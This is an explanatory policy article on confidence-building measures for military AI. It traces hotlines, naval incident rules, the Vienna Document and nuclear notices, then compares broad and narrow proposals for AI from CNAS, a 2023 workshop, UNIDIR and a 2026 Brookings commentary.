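# Confidence-building measures for military and security uses of AI

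## What confidence-building measures are and how they have worked

Confidence-building measures are arrangements by which states make their military conduct or intentions clearer to one another. Familiar examples include hotlines between leaders, advance notices of exercises and missile tests, and visits by foreign observers. The United States and the Soviet Union developed the first ones during the Cold War, European governments extended them to armies in the 1970s, and diplomats have since applied the idea to outer space and computer security. In recent years, researchers and some governments have proposed similar measures for military uses of AI, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents. How much to expect from such a channel depends largely on what the older measures required of states and what happened when governments relied on them.

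*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, adopts the UN's description of confidence-building measures: "planned procedures to prevent hostilities, to avert escalation, to reduce military tensions" and to build trust. A state that joins one usually keeps all its weapons, whereas arms control sets agreed limits on the number, type or use of weapons. The two categories overlap somewhat. *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) counts arms control as one kind of "capability-based" measure and puts hotlines and regular talks in a separate, "behaviour-based" class. Verification is how one party checks that another keeps a promise, for example with satellites that count missile silos or the instruments that American and Soviet scientists set up at each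 other's nuclear test sites in 1988. Confidence-building measures include either a little verification or none.

Puscas describes confidence-building measures as voluntary and non-binding, which has made them hard to enforce but has at times made states more willing to join. But the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea and the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents are legally binding, so legal force is a poor test of what counts as a confidence-building measure. Puscas also notes that the measures do not address the causes of a conflict, and that a government can apply them selectively, use them to deceive, or lose interest after a change of leadership.

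### The problem they answer

A war can begin even when neither government wants one. A captain may misjudge a turn and ram a rival's destroyer, a radar crew may mistake a research rocket for a missile, or an army may gather for an exercise that, to the country across the border, looks much like preparation for an invasion. The other side then has to decide what it is seeing, often quickly, and may fear that waiting would be a worse mistake than acting.

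Fear of attack can be enough to make a government strike first, even if it prefers peace. Suppose it counts peace as a loss of zero, striking first as a loss of *a*, and being struck first as a larger loss, *b*. If it puts the probability of an attack at *p*, waiting has an expected loss of *p* × *b*, so striking first looks better once *p* exceeds *a*/*b*. With *a* at 60 and *b* at 100, the government would strike if it thought an attack more than 60 per cent likely. Its rival can make the same calculation, so each side's fear gives the other more reason to fear an attack. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Real cabinets do not calculate like this, but the model shows how arms control differs from confidence-building measures. Arms control mainly changes *a* and *b*, for instance by removing weapons that make a first strike advantageous, while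 confidence-building measures leave those values unchanged and aim to lower *p*, each side's estimate of how likely the other is to attack.

Confidence-building measures can raise or lower *p*. *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) points out that once states have a routine of notices and visits, others can spot a departure from it. A missing notice is then a useful warning, even between governments that do not trust each other at all.

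### The hotline

According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, and a conference of experts on the subject in Geneva in 1958 recessed without conclusive results. That same year, Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, suggested to American officials a direct link between the American and Soviet leaders. The idea remained part of broad disarmament plans until after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States proposed it as a separate step. The two countries signed the agreement in June 1963. Kennedy (1963) called it a first step against war "by accident or miscalculation".

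The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) imposes few obligations. Each government must look after the communications link on its own territory, keep it working continuously and deliver any message promptly to its head of government, but neither has to send a message or answer one. An annex requires each side to supply the other with four sets of teleprinters in the supplier's language, with a year's spare parts. Each side also gives the tapes for decoding its messages to the other side's embassy in its own capital.

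The Moscow-Washington hotline was a teleprinter link because its designers distrusted the telephone. Simon and Simon (2017) explain in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* that speech invites haste, outbursts and bad translation. Operators tested the line every hour. According to eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool*, the Pentagon often sent baseball scores as test messages, and the Kremlin preferred passages of classic Russian literature.

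According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the first substantive hotline message reached Washington at 7:59 a.m. on 5 June 1967. War had broken out hours earlier between Israel and its Arab neighbours, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson to urge a ceasefire. The two sides exchanged twenty messages in six days. Of the eleven known episodes of hotline use in the Cold War, this is the only one whose messages scholars can readily read, so much of what can be said about hotlines is based on it.

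The hotline's record that week was mixed. Neither side had used it from 12 May to 4 June, when the leaders might still have prevented the war. Kosygin's opening message could have waited a few hours for an ambassador to deliver it, and Simon and Simon suspect that the Soviet leadership had drafted it before the fighting started, to buy time for its allies.

The next day's exchange went somewhat better. Egypt alleged that American carrier aircraft had joined the attack on it, and the Soviet press repeated the charge. Johnson, in *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, called the allegation false and gave a reason the Soviet government could check: "you know where our carriers are". The Soviet government asked its ships in the Mediterranean, which confirmed the American account, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet press. But Kosygin never told Johnson about the enquiry,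 and American diplomats kept rebutting a charge that the Soviet government had privately dropped.

On 8 June the hotline worked as its designers had hoped. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the American fleet sent aircraft towards it. A Soviet observer would have seen American warplanes heading for a war zone. Johnson sent word over the hotline, and documents reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* show that officials also told the Soviet chargé that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Kosygin, who first heard of the attack from Johnson's message, passed the news to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. Johnson's message would now be called an incident notification, in which one government tells another about an accident or malfunction that the other could misread.

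Two days later Kosygin used the same machine to threaten action, "including military", if Israel did not stop. Six messages followed in just over three hours. The Americans made no counter-threat and reported that Israel had accepted the ceasefire. Simon and Simon credit the outcome to calm judgment in Washington, and they judge the hotline a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis. Its speed can even do harm, since leaders may act before slower sources have reported. On 10 June a KGB officer sounded out an American official over lunch about the likely response to a Soviet intervention, but it was too late for the answer to matter.

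Transmission logs in the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* show that people, rather than the hotline, caused most of the delay in one exchange between Moscow and Washington. On the evening of 6 June, Soviet operators sent a message at 6:07, Washington time. It reached the American terminal at 6:10 and President Johnson at 6:15, and his reply left more than two hours later, at 8:23.

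### Rules for ships and aircraft

Unlike the hotline, which only gave leaders a way to communicate, the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules on what officers could not do. McKinney (2019), in a review of the book *Incidents at Sea*, recounts that more than a hundred airmen died in the 1950s in clashes over and around Soviet territory. By 1967, American and Soviet warships were scraping hulls in the Sea of Japan. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviets accepted, apparently because they feared that their own young officers might do something rash.

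Under the terms FAS summarises, ships must steer clear of the other side's formations and keep a safe distance when on surveillance. Neither side may simulate attacks on the other's ships or aircraft, and each must give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft. A 1973 protocol also banned mock attacks on civilian vessels. The European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016) lists the signalling duties, including the signal a ship must raise before launching or landing aircraft.

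The U.S. Navy's standing orders, *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), turn treaty rules into instructions for ship captains. A captain who thinks the Russian side has broken the rules must report it by message at once and send a written report within 15 working days, with a chronology, a chart and preferably video. The navy then raises the matter with the Russian naval attaché. Under the orders, this exchange is expressly not a diplomatic protest. Matters the attachés cannot settle go to a yearly meeting of the two navies.

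That meeting went ahead even when relations were poor. In the spring of 1980, months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of harassing the USS *Harlan County* in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts that the head of the US Navy considered postponing the review. A legal adviser objected that a delay might let Moscow treat the agreement as broken, and that the review existed to deal with such complaints. The delegation went but cut the banquets. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that some kinds of Soviet harassment had stopped after the Americans raised them, and that American pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers after Soviet complaints.

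Lehman reported in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, and the book that McKinney reviews finds that they fell dramatically in number and severity. McKinney objects that the evidence is almost all American, with virtually no Russian sources. A fall after 1972 also doesn't show that the agreement caused it, because relations were improving in that decade anyway. The changes of practice that Lehman described seem better evidence that the agreement made the sea safer, because they connect particular complaints with particular results.

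The agreement's gaps are clearer than its successes. It covers submarines only when they are on the surface, and it sets no fixed minimum distance between units, an issue the U.S. Naval Institute describes as still unresolved after 45 years. Its rules also stop at the edge of territorial waters, so they did not clearly apply when Soviet ships rammed two American warships just off Crimea in 1988. A related 1989 agreement covered land and territorial waters, and it names hazardous interference with the other side's command and control networks as a danger to avoid.

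The consultations continued for decades, with some breaks of several years, and the two navies met in Moscow in May 2021, as MilitarySpot reported in *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual Consultations*. High-level talks between the two militaries stopped that autumn, months before Russia invaded Ukraine, and resumed only under an agreement of February 2026, according to gCaptain (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arms, ended on the day of that agreement. The militaries kept an emergency line while the talks were suspended, The Week noted in *US, Russia restart military dialogue as treaty ends*.

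### Counting troops in Europe

On land, governments feared an invasion disguised as an exercise. The Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states signed in 1975, therefore set a notification threshold, the agreed level above which a notice is due. A state planning manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops was supposed to notify all the other signatories 21 days ahead. The commitment was political and voluntary, and in the Soviet Union it covered only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of the frontier with other European states. Governments tightened the terms at Stockholm in 1986 and then in successive editions of the Vienna Document from 1990.

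| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna Document, 2011 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice due for | more than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
| Days of notice | 21 | 42 | 42 |
| Foreign observers | by invitation, at the host's choice | compulsory from 17,000 troops | compulsory from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
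| Inspections a state must accept | none | up to three a year | up to three a year, plus visits to check declared units |

The main change is in the last row. In late summer 1986 the Soviet Union accepted inspection on its own territory, which allowed others to check notices on the ground. Under the Vienna Document, a state has 24 hours to answer an inspection request, and the team may enter within 36 hours of the request. However, an edition of the document in the FAS archive lets a state turn down a visit because the unit is unavailable, up to five times and for no more than 30 days in a year. The 42-day rule also doesn't apply to exercises that commanders call without warning their own troops.

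Planners can also keep an exercise just under a threshold to avoid the obligations above it. For their Zapad exercise of 2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops, 300 short of the figure that would have obliged them to invite observers. Western governments thought the true number was far higher. In February 2022 Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania invoked the Vienna Document to ask Belarus how many troops and tanks would take part in a joint exercise with Russia. The Russian ambassador in Minsk replied on television that the forces were below the limit and there was "nothing to worry about", as the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document* records. NATO's secretary general had put the Russian contingent at about 30,000. Two weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, partly from Belarus. The document was never likely to prevent the attack, since it addresses wars that nobody wants. It did give the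 neighbours a formal way to ask about the troops, and the evasive answer had some value as a warning.

The 2011 edition of the Vienna Document is still current. The 56 states then in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) agreed on it through nine decisions in 2010 and 2011, and the OSCE took pride in keeping political quarrels out of the work. Miotto thinks another update is unlikely soon.

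### Notices of launches and accidents

In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, an office in each capital with a dedicated link to the other. The centers are meant for routine notices that various agreements require, such as announcements of missile tests. Duty officers exchange these in fixed formats and leave crises to the hotline between heads of government.

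In May 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and area of impact. Radar operators can then compare any launch they detect with the notice. The flight itself shows whether the notice was accurate, so no inspection is needed. Notification can still fail if the receiving government does not pass the notice to its radar crews. In January 1995 Russian radar crews took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. Norway had told Moscow of the launch weeks before, but the notice had not reached the crews.

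States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986 in response to the Soviet Union's silence about Chernobyl. Reactor four exploded in the early hours of 26 April, and the Soviet government told other countries nothing for more than two days, until workers at Sweden's Forsmark power station had found fallout on their shoes and the Swedish government had begun asking questions. The convention requires a party to notify "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, the countries that an accident may affect, and to tell them what happened, when and where. The duty applies where a release crosses or may cross a border and could matter for radiological safety in another state. It does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though a state may choose to report them.

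The convention's wording lets the state that had the accident judge whether it must notify others. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists later traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied any release. The doses abroad were harmless, so the convention may not have required a notice, but Russia's neighbours again learned of the cloud from their own instruments.

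### The cyber measures

When diplomats turned to computer attacks, they reused many of these measures. A UN expert group reported on the subject in 2010, and the OSCE adopted sixteen voluntary cyber measures in two sets, in 2013 and 2016. In Miotto's summary, they range from exchanging papers on doctrine and strategy to reporting software vulnerabilities. States also name contact points, so that a government that sees an attack coming from a neighbour's network knows whom to call. The UN opened a worldwide directory of such contacts in May 2024, and more than a hundred states had joined within about a year.

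Membership is easy to count, and the UN sends test messages to see who answers. Much less is known about how states use these channels during real attacks, because governments seldom disclose those exchanges. One exception is a warning the United States sent Russia about interference in the American election. The Obama administration sent it on 31 October 2016 through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two countries had agreed in 2013 to use for cyber incidents as well. The warning's effect is still disputed.

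Research that Miotto reviews finds that even countries that distrust one another are likely to exchange doctrines and describe how they organise their cyber forces, but are unlikely to let rivals watch a cyber exercise, since that would expose what they can do. Armies went through the same argument and eventually let foreign officers observe their exercises. Cyber forces have not yet done so, and Miotto expects the same reluctance over AI software.

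### What is different about AI

Most of the Cold War measures dealt with things that a rival could count or watch, such as divisions, destroyers and missiles in flight. AI is software, and it has no obvious counterpart to a figure like 9,000 troops. A developer can copy a model or change its behaviour with an update, and the drone that carries it looks the same afterwards. An inspector who tested a system could not be sure that the army was still using the same version later. The test itself might also be inconclusive. Miotto finds much uncertainty about whether anyone can effectively check that military AI behaves as its designers intended.

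The same techniques also serve civilian and military ends, which makes it hard, as Romansky writes, to tell what a system is for. Under the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, navies could identify military ships by their hull markings and flags. Private companies lead the development of AI, so a government may not know what its own firms have built, or may learn of a failure late, and it can only notify others of incidents it knows about. AI companies are also outside the military chain of command, which could hold naval officers to the 1972 rules.

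AI changes faster than diplomats can define it, and the Vienna Document has not been updated since 2011. AI may also speed up military operations. Johnson could take two hours to reply in 1967 because fleets and armies moved slowly enough to allow it. Puscas gives the example of a drone that strays into a neighbour's airspace at a tense moment. If the neighbour's air defences also respond automatically, a message between capitals could arrive too late to prevent an exchange of fire, though it might still help prevent a second one.

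Outsiders also have difficulty inspecting AI systems. Kosygin could check what Johnson told him about the carriers because Soviet ships were close enough to observe them. AI systems are often opaque even to the people who build them, and Romansky argues that this opacity, together with the systems' military value, encourages secrecy. A government that reported a malfunction in good faith might be unable to show that the malfunction was real.

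Miotto proposes applying the old measures to the equipment that carries the software, not to the software itself. If a state sends drones with AI navigation to patrol a border, the neighbour may care more about why they are there than about how well the navigation works, and a notice can address that concern. This approach seems right for border drones, but it helps less with another failure that Puscas lists, in which an air defence system fires at an object that is no threat. That danger comes from the software, and knowing exactly where the launcher is does not help a neighbour foresee it.

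## The case for confidence-building measures for AI, broad and narrow

People who want confidence-building measures for AI think every state shares an interest in avoiding accidental war. A government may be willing to fight a war, but it does not want to stumble into one because a drone's software misjudged a border. The American defence scholars Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre start from this premise in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They point out that both Cold War superpowers accepted that war might come but wanted any war to follow from a deliberate decision. Because this interest is so narrow, even deeply hostile states can share it. Measures that serve it do not require rivals to trust each other, and most of them leave each side's weapons alone.

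AI adds ways for an unwanted war to begin. A patrol commander can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", because people can work out what an order leaves unsaid. An autonomous vehicle follows its programming, even in situations its programmers did not foresee. If it opens fire, the other side can't tell whether its government intended the attack. If it has lost its radio link, its government may be unable to recall it after both sides have agreed to stop fighting. Horowitz and Scharre compare this with the Battle of New Orleans, which two armies fought because news that their governments had made peace had not yet reached them.

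They also worry that a military afraid of falling behind may cut testing short before it fields a system, and that a rival that suspects this may do the same. In 2021 they took this "race to the bottom" on safety seriously, though they thought talk of an AI arms race was overblown.

The case is also practical. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings*, argue that a few governments can agree on a voluntary measure with less bargaining than a treaty needs, change it as the technology changes, and drop it if it fails. They also see an opening for AI companies to share safety methods, because research that makes a model safer is largely separate from research that makes it more capable. For example, a company can tell others how it stops a model from explaining bomb-making without telling them how it made the model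 more capable.

Horowitz and Scharre also give an example from outside the Cold War, the disputed border between India and China in the Himalayas. The rules the two countries had agreed on for the border did not prevent deadly fighting there in 2020. But both sides generally refrained from using firearms, as agreements of 1996 and 2005 required, which probably limited the number of deaths. Advocates expect confidence-building measures for AI to have benefits on roughly this scale, keeping some disputes smaller than they would otherwise have been but not ending them.

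### Rules for autonomous vehicles

The proposal closest to a Cold War original is CNAS's "international autonomous incidents agreement". Like the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, it would set rules for how military vehicles behave near another country's forces, but the vehicles would be autonomous. States would tell each other about planned deployments in disputed areas, and their militaries would meet to settle complaints. They might also keep a hotline for ongoing incidents.

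Horowitz and Scharre also draw on an older model, prize law, which European states developed from the twelfth century. It set rules for which vessels warships and privateers could attack, how they had to mark their own, and what they had to do with captured cargo and crews. A government could not control a captain far out at sea but might have to answer for what he did, and the owner of an autonomous vessel is in much the same position.

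Rules of this kind avoid one of the main difficulties with AI, which is that outside observers cannot read a system's code. If the rules described outward behaviour, a state could judge whether a rival was obeying them without inspecting any software. The crew of a passing ship, for example, can see whether a drone kept its distance.

The best rules would also leave those who broke them worse off. For instance, an army that fakes a surrender teaches its enemy to ignore real ones. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that a state could announce that its autonomous ships will fire back if fired on, but will never fire first. If every state did this, none would have a reason to let its autonomous ships start shooting. The weak point seems to be the sensor that detects whether a shot has been fired. If one ship falsely detected a shot, it would fire on the other, which would fire back, even though both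 were following the rule.

History also gives grounds for caution. In the First World War, submarine commanders could obey prize law only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack, and they soon stopped obeying it. In 1998 and 2014, the United States and China signed agreements on military encounters at sea and in the air, but incidents between them have continued. However, Horowitz and Scharre note that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, argued in 2020 for confidence-building measures with the United States that would include military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as his example.

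Two smaller ideas go with the agreement. States could mark autonomous vehicles with paint, lights or radio signals to show how far they act on their own. Fighter pilots already do something similar when they tip a wing to show the missiles under it. But the missiles are visible proof that the aircraft is armed, while a mark doesn't prove how autonomous a drone is, and a mark that rivals trusted but misunderstood could be worse than none. States could also close some areas to autonomous vehicles, such as demilitarised zones or the routes of airliners. But the places that most need such a rule are those whose ownership is disputed, and a government may fear that keeping its drones out would weaken its claim.

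### Testing and nuclear command

CNAS lists increasingly demanding steps that states could take to counter the race to the bottom on safety. Leaders could say publicly that their militaries will test AI properly. States could publish how they test without publishing the results, much as the United States promotes legal reviews of new weapons but keeps its own reviews private. They could agree on common test standards. Their civilian scientists could also work together on AI safety, much as American and Soviet space scientists worked together on the Apollo-Soyuz mission of 1975.

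The objection to all of these measures is that a rival that learns to test its AI well will field better weapons. Horowitz and Scharre accept this and leave each government to weigh the danger of a rival's reliable AI against the danger of its unreliable AI. The answer probably depends on the system. Everyone is safer if a neighbour's early-warning software works, but a country at war would want its enemy's targeting software to fail.

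Shoker and colleagues suggest a step that gives away even less, in which a state names the officials who must approve a worrying system and the capabilities that need their approval. They also suggest that even adversaries might develop basic tests together, citing a study of AI in nuclear command by Alexa Wehsener and others at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank.

CNAS proposes that nuclear states promise to have a human decide on every launch. It also proposes that they keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed submarines and aircraft, so that someone on board could physically stop a launch if the software failed or an intruder took it over. These two proposals come closer to arms control than anything else in the study, although states would give up little by banning uncrewed launchers, since none was known to deploy one in 2021.

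A serious objection to the promise of human control is that a government afraid of losing its leaders in a first strike may want a system that retaliates automatically, as the Soviet Union's Perimeter reportedly could in part. Leaders who are sure of retaliation can wait when a warning is unclear. Without such a system, they may feel more pressure to fire early. Horowitz and Scharre reply that cheating on the promise would do other states little harm, because most governments would sign only if they already kept humans in charge. The promise is therefore safe to accept, but it would change the behaviour of few states and would mainly let governments tell others what they already do.

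### The 2023 workshop on general-purpose models

Horowitz and Scharre wrote mostly about drones and warning systems. By 2023 attention had moved to foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society to discuss which confidence-building measures would suit these models. Since private companies build most of them, Shoker and colleagues expected companies to carry out many of the measures alongside governments or in their place.

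The participants were concerned with two kinds of confusion. One is over whether a message is real, as with the forged video in March 2022 that showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender. The other is over who or what made a decision. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after its Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft as military. The commander of a nearby American ship had correctly judged it to be civilian, but he trusted Aegis over his own judgment and said nothing. A call between the two governments could hardly have come in time to save the airliner, but it might have helped to explain the attack afterwards.

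The workshop's first proposal was a crisis hotline. Rivals could use it to find out whether a person or a machine was behind an attack, and to tell each other in advance which acts they would not tolerate. The participants thought the hotline might work only if both sides already agreed on how dangerous the models were.

The participants also wanted incident sharing for AI failures that affect international security. Airlines, hospitals and computer security teams collect reports of accidents and near misses so that others can avoid repeating them. The participants suggested a central body like the emergency response teams that handle computer attacks, but they could not settle what would count as an incident. Discovering that a model can design a toxin is very different from a propagandist using an ordinary model to write spam. They also could not say why a company or a government would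 report honestly.

Companies already publish system cards, which describe a model's purpose, its failures and the results of red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Makers of aircraft and medicines produce similar documents. A card gives outsiders information about a model without giving them the model. Shoker and colleagues want cards for military systems to describe how operators might rely on the model too much, so that a foreign government could better understand an accident. But outsiders can rarely check a card, and a state might exaggerate a model's abilities to deter a rival or understate them to hide an advantage.

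Partly for that reason, the participants also wanted states to do some joint red teaming. Their example was Locked Shields, a yearly cyber exercise that drew more than two thousand experts from 32 countries in 2022. NATO's cyber defence centre hosts it, so it is a better precedent for cooperation between friendly states than between rivals. Table-top exercises cost less, and in them officials talk through an imagined crisis and learn how the other side's emergency procedures work. Shoker and colleagues concede that even a simulation can be hard to organise where trust is low.

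The remaining proposals concern data and content. Companies could share collections of requests that a model should refuse, such as questions about making chemical or biological weapons, along with tests of whether it refuses them. American arms export rules restrict what companies may pass to foreigners, so they would have to begin with public information. Refusals also work only against dangers that somebody has already found. The workshop also proposed labels and watermarks for AI-made content, which might help a government recognise a forged speech in a crisis.

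None of the named contributors to the proceedings came from a Chinese or Russian institution. The workshop is therefore fairly good evidence of what people in Western AI companies and think tanks were ready to suggest, but poor evidence of what a rival would accept. Shoker and colleagues admit they found no clear incentive for the most important states. One idea was to reward members with access to shared data, but the United States and China already have plenty of data.

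### What governments said they would accept

Puscas drew up ten possible confidence-building measures for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, after her 2022 paper and a 2023 survey of AI risks. In May 2024 she tested them on delegates from all of the UN's regional groups. The delegates scored each measure from 1 to 4, separately for how politically acceptable it was and how much good it would do.

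The most acceptable measure, at 3.7 on a four-point scale, was for states without a national AI strategy to promise to write one. Regular talks between militaries about situations that might escalate scored 3.4 for acceptability and 3.5 for impact, one of the best results overall. A code of conduct for autonomous weapons, which resembles the CNAS incidents agreement, scored 3.0 and 3.2. The delegates were least enthusiastic about a new UN expert group on the subject, which scored 2.5 and 2.7. Puscas suggests this is partly because small delegations cannot staff another forum. She warns that a larger group might have answered differently, and most of the gaps between scores are small. Still, the delegates seem to have preferred talks over new institutions.

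Puscas also looked at how well older measures had worked. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to file yearly forms about their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but many file late, inconsistently or not at all. Some send wrong information by mistake because ministries fail to coordinate or run out of time, and these errors can raise the suspicion that the forms were meant to remove. Her more hopeful example is outer space, where states agreed on measures without ever agreeing on what a space weapon is. This suggests that they need not define AI before they begin.

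Marijan (2025), in *Trust by Design?*, proposes a similar yearly report for military AI. States would describe their doctrine, the types of system they are building and any accidents or near misses. A UN registry might hold the reports, as the UN Register of Conventional Arms does for weapons. She also proposes that governments announce major tests and deployments of some autonomous systems and invite foreign observers to AI exercises. The experience with biological weapons is a warning for the registry in particular, since states that won't report on their laboratories seem unlikely to disclose details of their military software.

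European proposals build on existing instruments. Miotto's proposal to give notice of vehicles that carry AI would fit the Vienna Document. Romansky draws on the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which sorts civilian uses of AI into four levels of risk. It bans uses at the highest level, places duties on those at the middle two, and leaves those at the lowest to voluntary codes of conduct. The Act does not cover purely military systems, but she thinks negotiators in military talks could borrow its method by first agreeing on which uses are most dangerous and then looking for ways to make them safer. She also argues that exchanging information can build confidence without verification. The comparison is limited because the Act is binding law and companies that ignore it risk losing access to a large market, a threat that rival militaries do not face.

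The proposers draw some of the parallels in the table themselves, and the others are the nearest older equivalents.

| Measure | Older tool | Risk it addresses | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on incidents between autonomous systems | Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972; prize law | An accidental clash that looks deliberate | CNAS |
| Marks showing a vehicle's autonomy | Ships' flags and markings | Misjudging what a vehicle will do | CNAS |
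| Areas closed to autonomous vehicles | Demilitarised zones | Clashes in disputed places | CNAS |
| Common test standards | Industrial standards | Rushed, unreliable systems | CNAS, Puscas |
| Joint civilian safety research | Apollo-Soyuz mission, 1975 | Failures that nobody yet knows how to prevent | CNAS |
| Human control of nuclear launches | Crews on bombers and submarines | Nuclear use through a malfunction | CNAS |
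| Regular military talks | Yearly US-Soviet naval reviews | Escalation that neither side planned | CNAS, Puscas |
| Crisis hotline | Moscow-Washington hotline, 1963 | Doubt over who or what ordered an attack | Shoker and colleagues |
| Incident sharing | Aviation safety reports; computer emergency teams | Repeated failures of the same kind | Shoker and colleagues |
| System cards | Papers for aircraft and medicines | Ignorance of a model's abilities and limits | Shoker and colleagues |
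| Joint red teaming and table-top exercises | Locked Shields cyber exercise | Hidden dangers; confusion in an emergency | Shoker and colleagues |
| Shared test data | No close equivalent between states | Models that help people to make weapons | Shoker and colleagues |
| Labels on AI-made content | Technical standards in the media industry | Forged messages in a crisis | Shoker and colleagues |
| Notice of major tests and deployments | Notices of exercises, Helsinki, 1975 | Surprise | Marijan |
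| Yearly reports on military AI | UN Register of Conventional Arms | Fear of secret programmes | Marijan |

### The narrow programme

Some supporters of cooperation think most of this list asks too much. In May 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold talks on AI. Two months later, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), proposed a goal for those talks. Technical experts from government agencies on both sides would meet regularly and explain how they find and reduce the dangers of AI models. The two sides would not bargain over commitments.

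The experts would begin with a short list of dangers that both countries can treat as technical problems: models that help people attack computer networks, models that help them build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and models whose mistakes could damage power grids or other vital services. Each side would describe how it tests models before release and keeps them under control. Each would then voluntarily act on what it learned, whatever the other did. MacCarthy and Schonander call this "parallel", a word they borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank.

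MacCarthy and Schonander cite a precedent from 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to them, the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Each had already decided on the policy for its own reasons, so neither had to worry much about whether the other would cheat.

MacCarthy and Schonander care so much about who attends because of a less successful meeting in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, to discuss military uses of AI. China sent political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted to politics and trade, which they blame on the mismatch. They feared a repeat in 2026 because of rumours that China might send Cai Qi, one of its most senior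 party leaders. They advised Washington to match his rank and to bring engineers as well.

One meeting is weak evidence. China may also have sent diplomats because it wanted to talk about trade, in which case better-matched delegations would have had the same argument. Marijan reports that China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, spoke about the need for trust in a March 2025 discussion and also complained about American limits on chip exports.

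That complaint bears on the firmest part of the narrow programme, its list of excluded subjects. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the talks. They would not let American officials use the talks to press China to give up open models, which anyone can download and change, because China would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry. They would also exclude Chinese access to the most capable American models, a subject too politically contentious in Washington. They reason that people who disagree about chips can still agree about safety. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter export controls, also wants them kept out of the safety talks. But the support they cite for this separation is American, and the controls are meant to hold back China.

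### Where the two programmes part

The broad and narrow programmes differ partly over whose behaviour is the problem. Horowitz and Scharre worry that one state will misread another, so they concentrate on armed forces. MacCarthy and Schonander worry more about criminals, terrorists and faulty software. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, similarly said the talks aimed to make sure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". An exchange about testing models for knowledge of biological weapons could prevent some of the accidents and attacks that a government might blame on its rival. But it does little to help a state understand its rival's military, and if one state's autonomous ship fired on the other's patrol boat, it would give neither navy a rule to cite or an officer to call.

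The two programmes also differ over who should take part. MacCarthy and Schonander would start with the United States and China and perhaps expand later into a network of specialist officials with no power to regulate. Some of the delegates Puscas consulted objected to starting small, because small groups would develop their own standards, which others might never adopt. Others pointed out that regional measures, and some bilateral ones, had made good progress in other fields. Both have a point, and the right number of countries depends on the danger. Two may be enough for a channel about the most capable models, since most of those come from American and Chinese companies, but an agreement between Washington and Beijing would do nothing about Indian and Pakistani drones.

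The sharpest disagreement is over commitments. MacCarthy and Schonander reject McGuire's hope for agreements that would place some limits on AI development in both countries. They think even the "crisis management mechanism" proposed by the analyst Paul Triolo, with agreed red lines, goes further than the next round of talks could. The UNIDIR scores give a rough idea of the trade-off between acceptability and impact. Sharing good practice in testing, which is close to what MacCarthy and Schonander want, scored 3.5 for acceptability and 3.2 for impact. Agreeing on principles for the riskiest uses of AI, perhaps in a joint declaration, scored 3.2 for acceptability and 3.6 for impact, so the delegates thought this more ambitious step would do more good but be harder to get.

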